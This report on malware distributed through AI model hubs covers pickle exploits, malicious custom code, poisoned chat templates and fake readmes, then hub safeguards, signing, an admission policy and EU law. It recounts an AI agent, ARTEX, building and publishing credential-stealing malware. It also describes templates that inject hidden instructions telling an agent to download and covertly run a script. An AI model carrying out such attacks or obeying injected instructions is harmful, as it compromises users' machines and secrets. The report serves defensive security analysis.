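Attackers have used model hubs to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and take control of other people's machines. The earliest reported cases relied mostly on pickle files. By 2026, attackers were also using custom Python code and chat templates, and persuading people through readmes to run scripts themselves. Researchers can usually tell what a malicious repository would do, but seldom whether it harmed anyone.

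### Pickle files

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in early 2024, describes about 100 models with harmful payloads. About 95% used PyTorch and the rest used Keras, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

The best-known of them, `baller423/goober2`, opened a reverse shell when someone loaded it with PyTorch, whose loader was unrestricted by default at the time. The shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network. A near-copy from another account connected to a different address, and its model card warned people not to download it. JFrog concluded that the authors might be researchers. The company connected to the attacker's server from a decoy machine full of fake secrets, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later.

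Hugging Face labelled unsafe pickles but let people download them. It blocked another model from the second account after several users reported it. JFrog inferred from these reports that the users were victims, though the users may only have inspected the file.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described the two malformed pickles that picklescan had missed. They also opened a reverse shell, but the files were in a type of archive that PyTorch's loader doesn't open, so an ordinary load would have failed before reaching the pickle. A victim would have had to unpack the file first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept. It had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. One was called `ballr7`, which resembles the names JFrog had published a year earlier, but ReversingLabs does not link its findings to JFrog's.

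A similar pickle appeared in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose settings file specified a 24-layer language model, although its weight file was only 10 kilobytes. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. The hub's scanners had either found no issue or not finished, and Hugging Face removed the model after the researchers reported it. PyTorch's restricted loader, which had been the default for over a year, should have blocked the payload.

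Other pickles had a more obviously criminal purpose. Peles's *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* describes a fake DeepSeek model that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The PyTorch format was a clue that the model was fake, since DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* covers PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote-access malware.

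### Custom Python code

In autumn 2026, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. They posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. Loading one of these models with the trust flag on was enough to run the attacker's code, which ran before any weights loaded. Antipov (2026) summarises the company's report in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

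The code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed competing miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The most popular repository, which contained no model, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. This is some of the best evidence of actual victims in these cases.

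Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the related accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked the most popular one, but a copy under another account was still available when Antipov wrote on 31 October. Hugging Face's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog had not flagged the Python code.

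On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published its own malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. A new account uploaded a fake Llama model that collected passwords and access tokens from the machine that loaded it, then saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This traffic could look like normal hub use on a company's network monitor.

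The attacker tried three ways of getting code to run:

- **Import:** `auto_map` pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had set the trust flag.
- **Deserialise:** two pickles contained the same code, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks.
- **Render:** the chat template tried to escape from Jinja, which the sandbox in transformers blocks.

Someone with up-to-date versions of PyTorch and transformers was therefore at risk only if they allowed custom code.

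Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had built it and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, database credentials and a task list. From the leaked data, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the publisher was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it. The agent was also running a phishing server, so the upload was probably more than a harmless demonstration.

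Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code looked for settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victim other than the agent.

### Scripts and programs that users ran themselves

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in the repository `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The attacker had copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script first printed fake training output, then fetched its real commands from a public website. The attacker could therefore change the payload without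 editing the repository.

On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and files. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently. In this classification, the action is "run" because the user started the script directly. Safetensors, a restricted pickle loader and the trust flag would have made no difference.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from April, under another account, with nearly the same script.

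Attackers also use the hub simply as file storage. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that one group hosted Android malware for fake security apps there. Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. In December, Fadilpašić's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reported pages that led visitors to password-stealing malware. None of these attacks required anyone to load a model, so they shouldn't be counted as cases of malicious models.

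### Poisoned templates and Malspark's scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious templates and hidden programs. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these repositories contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

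Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of which were empty and named after models people expected soon. It then uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program appended after the last tensor. Their chat templates were clean at first.

On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. Pasting this command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, extracted the program from the GGUF file and started it. The program could steal passwords and wallets, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model or reading its answers did not start the program.

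The other three models, from the account timdedid, were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script from a hacked website and run it out of sight. Düzgün did not recover what the script would have installed, so the final purpose is unknown.

The trigger was common, but the attack worked only if the agent had the right tool and the model complied. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B usually failed to carry out the attack. The timdedid model is smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, and may have failed at least as often.

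Both attackers advertised their models as uncensored. Stokel-Walker counted thousands of uncensored models on the hub, so another one from an unfamiliar publisher would not look unusual.

The five models were still online on 27 November, and Hugging Face has since disabled them. Faisal reported that a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama on 28 November.

### What the scan could not find

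Düzgün's scan found five malicious models out of 3.27 million, all in GGUF repositories, where the rate was about one in 45,000. The scan covered only certain methods and was not designed to find malicious pickles or Python code, such as the fake Qwen2 models. ModelShield had found many more malicious models, mostly pickles, in a much smaller set of new uploads that spring.

The scan had limits even for GGUF files. They held 2.56 petabytes of weights, so Düzgün presumably compared each file's header with its size instead of reading everything. That comparison would miss a program hidden in the weights.

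The scan examined 572,184 chat templates. A template that contains a PowerShell command is easy to recognise, but one that tells the model to recommend a particular company's product would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary customisation.

What a scan finds also depends on when it runs. On 25 November, the Mir2k templates were clean, so a scan that day could have detected the attack only from the appended programs. The timdedid models had no appended program, so if that attacker had also waited to change the template, a scan before the change would have found nothing. The scan also couldn't count repositories that the hub had already removed, including ARTEX's, which it had removed two days before.

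### How to read the numbers

The title of Düzgün's report refers to "2400+ Victims", but he explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, so the number of people affected could be lower. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the program without the template that would get them to start it. This probably applies to many of the 1,946 Mir2k downloads, because they were counted only about a day after the template was added.

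Attackers can also fake popularity. Pluto Security cites the 244,000 downloads of `privacy-filter` as proof that even a clumsy attack can spread widely. If most of those downloads were fake, they better show how easily someone can manipulate the trending list. Manipulating the list is still dangerous because a high position attracts real users.

Counts of malicious models often include proofs of concept. JFrog described its roughly 100 models as having "real, harmful payloads", but also wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers or people seeking bug bounties. One of its examples was a model its own team had uploaded. JFrog's researchers later put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10, according to l33tdawg (2024). MalHug's count also included demonstrations. A demonstration with a working reverse shell can still expose the user's machine.

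Repository counts can also overstate the number of distinct malicious models. Of ARTEX's 13 repositories, nine were tests of a tokenizer loader, two were for storing stolen data, and the other two were malicious models. The three timdedid repositories contained the same model.

Most of these reports come from vendors. JFrog and ReversingLabs end theirs by promoting their products, and Düzgün promotes his free scanner, so they have an incentive to choose alarming cases and emphasise what other scanners missed. But they also publish file hashes and repository names, and Hugging Face removed many of the repositories they reported. The evidence that the malware exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for claims about its reach.

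Once the hub removes a repository, outsiders usually lose access to its files, history and download count. Some evidence survives elsewhere. HiddenLayer found that files from repositories connected with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face were still available to VirusTotal subscribers. Without such copies, later researchers have to rely on the finder's account.

### Whether attackers are moving away from pickle

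Attackers have good reason to abandon pickle, because PyTorch now blocks most malicious pickles by default and most popular new models come in other formats. ARTEX's second model, for example, dropped the pickles and kept the Python code. The campaigns with the most reported downloads in 2026 also relied on custom code or a script that the user ran.

However, researchers have also changed what they look for. In 2024, JFrog focused on model files, especially PyTorch and Keras, so it would probably have missed a poisoned template. Düzgün found the template attacks because he searched for them, more than a year after Pillar Security had demonstrated the method. Measuring a shift would require applying the same broad search to uploads from both 2024 and 2026, which nobody has done.

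Pickle attacks also continued in 2026, as the fake Qwen2 model in March and ModelShield's results show. The cases suggest that attackers have added new methods but still use pickle, though its share of attacks is unknown. Defenders still need to check pickle files, even though the latest headlines concern templates.

Social engineering is the hardest of these methods to address through file formats. The `privacy-filter` attacker, Mir2k and the fake prerequisites on ClawHub all relied on a person running something. Better loaders will not stop this, but a hub can look for copied model cards, suspicious likes and readmes with instructions to run a script.

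### The cases compared

The dates are when the finder published or identified the case.

| Case and finder | Action | What the user had to do | Payload's purpose | Downloads | Hub's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 models, early 2024 (JFrog) | Mostly deserialise | Load the model without restrictions | Mostly demonstrations; some reverse shells | No total given | Labelled unsafe pickles; blocked at least one model after user reports |
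| Two malformed pickles, February 2025 (ReversingLabs) | Deserialise | Unpack the file, then load the pickle | Reverse shell, probably a proof of concept | Not given | Removed within 24 hours; improved picklescan |
| `privacy-filter`, 7 May 2026 (HiddenLayer) | Run | Run a script on Windows | Stealing passwords, wallets and files | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Removed after the report |
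| Fake Qwen2 models, October 2026 (Pluto Security) | Import | Load the model with the trust flag on | Mining cryptocurrency; sometimes remote access | More than 32,000 in total | Removed accounts and blocked the main model; one copy remained on 31 October |
| ARTEX, 24 November 2026 (JFrog) | Import; also attempted deserialise and render | Allow custom code, or use an unprotected loader or template engine | Stealing credentials from model servers | Not given; no known outside victim | Disabled 13 repositories the same day |
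| Mir2k, 26 November 2026 (Düzgün) | Render, then run | Paste the model's command into PowerShell | Remote control, theft and mining | 1,946 | Disabled both models |
| timdedid, 26 November 2026 (Düzgün) | Render, then followed as an instruction | Use the model in an agent with PowerShell access | Running a downloaded script; final purpose unknown | 482 | Disabled all three models; a copy remained on Ollama on 28 November |

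## What hubs label, block and leave to the user

Hugging Face removed most of the malicious repositories that researchers reported to it in 2026. But its automatic scans only label files, and the other large hubs document fewer checks. This leaves the decision to load a file mostly to the user or the user's employer.

### Safeguards on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards that five hubs document. The table shows the position in early 2026, with additions for Hugging Face.

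| Hub | Review before publication | Automatic scanning | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None | Several scanners, after every upload | A `custom_code` tag and a banner |
| ModelScope | None documented | None documented | Only after download, about the trust flag |
| OpenCSG | None required; optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review every contribution | None documented | None documented |
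| PyTorch Hub | None | None documented | A prompt for unfamiliar repositories |

A hub may scan files without saying so, so "none documented" is only weak evidence that it does not scan them. OpenMMLab has no scanner but may still offer the strongest protection, because a person reads the code first. Manual review is practical for 16 repositories but not for three million.

Since October 2025, Hugging Face's file pages have also included scan results from VirusTotal (2025). ClamAV used to miss pickle exploits, but its developer, Cisco, says it can now detect deserialisation risks in `.pt` and `.pkl` files.

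The hubs mostly leave it to the loading library whether custom code runs by default, and a program built on that library can enable it without asking its users.

None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues recommend that hubs do this by default, but a hub can isolate code only on its own servers. Most people load models on their own machines, where only the loading library can set up the isolation. Siddiq and colleagues also propose a summary of risks at load time, which would be easier to adopt because the library already has to determine whether it will import Python or open a pickle.

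### Labels that show the format

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, labels weight files "SafeTensor" or "PickleTensor" and shows the results of a virus scan and a pickle scan. The format label is close to a classification by action, because SafeTensor files only need parsing while PickleTensor files need deserialising. The label helps even if both scans miss an attack, since users can choose SafeTensor files. But it describes only the weights, and image generators can also run custom nodes.

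Hugging Face tags repositories for their formats and for custom code, and *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub also lists the imports in each pickle. Users have to combine this information themselves. A single label such as "parse, render, import" would be easier to understand, but it would have to name the loader and settings it applies to.

### What happens to a flagged file

Hugging Face scans every file at each commit, which can take a few minutes. It marks each file with a badge and, if any file is unsafe, shows a warning for the whole repository. It advises the owner to remove the unsafe file, after which the repository appears safe again. Deleting a file normally leaves it in the version history, although owners can use the hub's API to delete large files from that history.

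Hugging Face gets the VirusTotal result by checking the file's hash against those of files VirusTotal has already analysed, not by running a new scan. Newly written malware has a new hash, so the lookup may return nothing.

Programs can also get the verdicts, but only by requesting them. Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* describes one request that returns a repository's security status and another that adds scan results to the file list. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user wanted to see the results before downloading models from the command line. The reply pointed to the expanded file list, which returns 50 entries at a time instead of 1,000 because it is more work for the server.

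Downloading a file takes a separate request, whose documented responses include redirects to the file but no refusal for a flagged one. The documentation also leaves out ordinary errors, such as a missing file, so the lack of a documented refusal doesn't prove that flagged files stay available, but other evidence does. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that Hugging Face usually flags models without removing them and that users download at their own risk. Protect AI reported in an older review that programs could load a flagged model without any warning.

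A company can close this gap by making its download program request the security status first and stop if the status is unsafe or the scans are unfinished. Several vendors sell this kind of enforcement. JFrog offers a proxy that blocks high-risk models before they reach a customer's network, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* mentions automatic blocking for paying customers. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes a check that gives each model an overall pass or fail. JFrog and Protect AI also supply the hub's free labels, so they have a commercial reason to leave blocking to their paid products.

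### Warning or blocking

False alarms are the main reason to warn instead of blocking. Most alerts concern harmless files, and JFrog cautions that not every model marked dangerous on Hugging Face is malicious. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, asked in *Unsafe classification and false-positive* how to contest a warning on its own model for rating the severity of software flaws. The reply quoted Hugging Face's disclaimer that users are responsible for checking safety. If the hub had blocked the file, CIRCL's users would have lost access to the model while CIRCL tried to find out how to contest the decision.

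Blocking would also affect legacy models and research. Mistral 7B, a popular language model, was available on Hugging Face only as a pickle for several months, according to Protect AI. Security researchers need dangerous samples to test their tools. Hugging Face illustrates a scanner report with `danger.dat`, a flagged file in a public test repository.

These are good arguments against blocking every flagged file, but weaker ones for letting programs download confirmed malware without warning. Someone whose script fetches the model directly won't see a warning on a web page. Relying on warnings also means each user must repeat an investigation that the hub could do once, and most users are less able to do it than the hub.

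A hub could treat suspected and confirmed malware differently, as ClawHub does for skills. The download library could refuse to download a suspicious file unless the user explicitly allows it in a setting, much as transformers does for custom code. For confirmed malware, the hub could remove public access and let researchers apply for it. Hugging Face already has a mechanism for this, since owners can require approval before anyone downloads their files. The hub would also need a published appeals process with a deadline, or an honest publisher's work could stay offline indefinitely after a mistaken verdict.

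### What provenance tools prove

Provenance tools help a user find out where an artifact came from and whether it has changed.

| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned revision | The user gets one exact version of the repository | Whether that version is safe, or fetches code from elsewhere |
| File hash | The bytes match a copy that someone recorded earlier | Whether anyone checked that copy properly |
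| Signed commit | Someone with a particular key made the change | Whether a thief had the key |
| Model signature | A particular person or organisation signed this set of files | What the files do when loaded |
| Bill of materials | The publisher's account of the components | Whether the account is complete and true |

A pinned version can disappear because Hugging Face lets an owner irreversibly merge a branch's history into one commit. A company that depends on an old version should keep its own copy.

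The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing whole models in 2025. It works in three steps:

1. The publisher's tool hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest, either with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity and records them in a public log.
3. The user's tool hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

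No step examines what the files do, so the Mir2k attacker could have produced valid signatures for both the clean and the poisoned templates.

Signatures are still useful when the user already trusts a publisher and an attacker controls only the publisher's hub account, a mirror or a cache. They only help if the user specifies whose signature to expect, because the attacker can add their own.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. CycloneDX's ML-BOM and the AI and dataset profiles of SPDX 3.0 extend the idea to AI (Garberding, 2026). They can list a model's training data, its weights and the base model it was fine-tuned from. If researchers find a poisoned template in a base model, a company with these records can quickly find which of its own models inherited it. A dishonest publisher can leave components out, so the company should generate its own list of the files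 and references that its loader follows.

### An admission policy

A company can keep its own store of approved models and let staff load models only from there. The policy below decides what enters the store. A repository usually involves several actions, and it has to meet the requirements in the row for each action.

| Action | Decision | Evidence required | Without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
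| Parse | Admit | The file passes its format's checks, the parser is current, and no reference leads outside the approved files | Isolate, or refuse if the file names a path on the user's disk |
| Deserialise | Convert to safetensors in a temporary container | The new file passes the format checks and gives the same outputs as the old one | Refuse |
| Render | Admit | The engine is sandboxed, and the template matches the original developer's or a reviewer has read it | Replace the template |
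| Import | Isolate | A reviewer has read an exact version of every file, including those from other repositories | Refuse |
| Build | Isolate | The base image has a fixed digest, the packages have fixed versions, and the build machine holds no publishing keys | Refuse |
| Run | Isolate | The program comes from an expected publisher, and someone has listed the files and network access it needs | Refuse |
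| Followed as an instruction | Isolate the agent | A reviewer has read the text, and the agent needs approval for actions that are hard to undo | Keep the text away from the agent |

Under this policy, a scan alert justifies a closer look, but a clean scan is not enough to meet the requirements in any row.

An approval applies to the reachable set *X*, the loader *L* and the settings *s* from the formal definition. The company should record the hash of everything in *X*, along with the loader's version, extras and settings. If any of these changes, the approval lapses. After a routine loader update, repeating the automatic checks is usually enough, but someone has to read any new Python code.

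The policy is burdensome for teams that try many models, mainly because reviewing custom code takes time. These teams could try models on an isolated machine and apply the policy only to the ones they keep.

### Two repositories under the policy

Suppose a company wants to use `northlake/invoice-reader`, an invented model that extracts amounts from scanned invoices. The hub has marked the model's pickle file unsafe because the file imports `getattr`, and the readme includes an instruction to run a set-up script.

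| Artifact | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` | Parse | Admit; add the Python file that `auto_map` names to the review |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | Deserialise | Convert, then discard the pickle |
| `modeling_invoice.py` | Import | Isolate, once a reviewer has read it |
| `train.py`, which nothing refers to | None | Leave out of the store |
| `setup.sh` | Run | Refuse; install the packages it lists from the company's usual source |

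Staff never load the pickle, so the Python code is the main remaining risk. The code will process confidential invoices, so its container should have no outbound network access in case the reviewer missed something.

The other invented repository, `harbour/chat-8b`, contains a single signed GGUF file. At the first review, the file has no data after its last tensor and its template matches the original developer's, so the company admits it. A month later, the publisher releases an update.

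| Check | At approval | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Valid | Valid |
| Hub's scans | No issue | No issue |
| Hash of the tensor data | Recorded | Unchanged |
| Hash of the template | Matches the original developer's | Different |

Because the template's hash has changed, the file goes back to a reviewer, who needs to compare only a few lines. The reviewer finds that the template now adds a hidden system message recommending one supplier whenever a user asks about office equipment. The company refuses the update and loses nothing, because the weights are the same. Its staff never receive the new template, but anyone who loads the newest version from the hub does. The signature correctly identifies the publisher as the source of the change, so the company has a reason to stop trusting the publisher.

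### Official guidance and the Cyber Resilience Act

Government advice broadly agrees with this policy. In 2023, a group of cybersecurity agencies led by the UK and the US advised developers to treat outside models as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them on import. In 2024, a group led by the US National Security Agency recommended inspecting imported models in a separate secure area before using them more widely. Following either set of advice is voluntary.

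The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security requirements for software and connected hardware that businesses supply in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the final official guidance.

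Hosting other people's software does not by itself make a hub responsible for it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) treats a host as a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. This condition appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own.

The Act also has a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organisations that support free software without selling it. A hub is unlikely to be the steward of millions of uploads. The recitals list hosting as one form of support, but a steward must also ensure the viability of particular software intended for commercial use. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that a foundation may have no duties for projects that it hosts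 but does not systematically support.

Hugging Face's role is different for its own libraries. One example in the draft treats a company that publishes a free library and uses it in a paid product as the library's steward. Hugging Face's work on transformers looks similar.

The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. A steward that provides a project's technical infrastructure must report severe incidents, and one that also provides engineers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, stewards, unlike manufacturers, do not face administrative fines.

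The Act will probably affect model hubs more through their business users. A manufacturer that builds an outside component into a product must exercise due diligence, even if the component is free. CMS's *AI in every product*, another law firm's analysis, finds that using an open model instead of a paid service makes little legal difference. The recitals suggest checking the component for a CE mark (the EU's conformity label), a history of security updates or known vulnerabilities, or testing it further. Most model repositories have no CE mark or vulnerability records, so manufacturers will often have to rely on their own tests. Records from an admission policy would help show that they ran those tests.

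### Where the law is unclear

The Act defines software as computer code, which the Commission's draft describes as machine code or source code. A `modeling_*.py` file clearly qualifies. A safetensors file contains neither, while a pickle is harder to classify because it contains instructions for an interpreter. Garberding treats AI systems as products under the Act, which is reasonable for a complete application but doesn't settle the status of a standalone weight file.

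It is also unclear which "open" models count as open source. Orrick explains that the source code must be publicly available under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many publishers withhold the training code or restrict how people may use the weights, and the Act doesn't specify what a model's source code is. Meshed Insights' *The CRA’s Impetus To Openness* points out that the steward category excludes software whose source is not public. A company that releases such a model commercially could therefore face a manufacturer's full duties.

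A hub's paid services could also make it the manufacturer of its software instead of the steward, because the recitals count software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform for monetising other services. Someone could argue that Hugging Face uses the transformers library this way to sell hosting. But people can use the library without buying anything, and the final guidance does not treat an optional support contract as a sale of the software. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Hosted inference and Spaces may instead come under NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity directive that covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

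People who upload models may also have duties under the EU's AI Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish on platforms such as Hugging Face could be liable despite the law's commitment not to interfere with science. The Commission may address the overlap between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act in later guidance.
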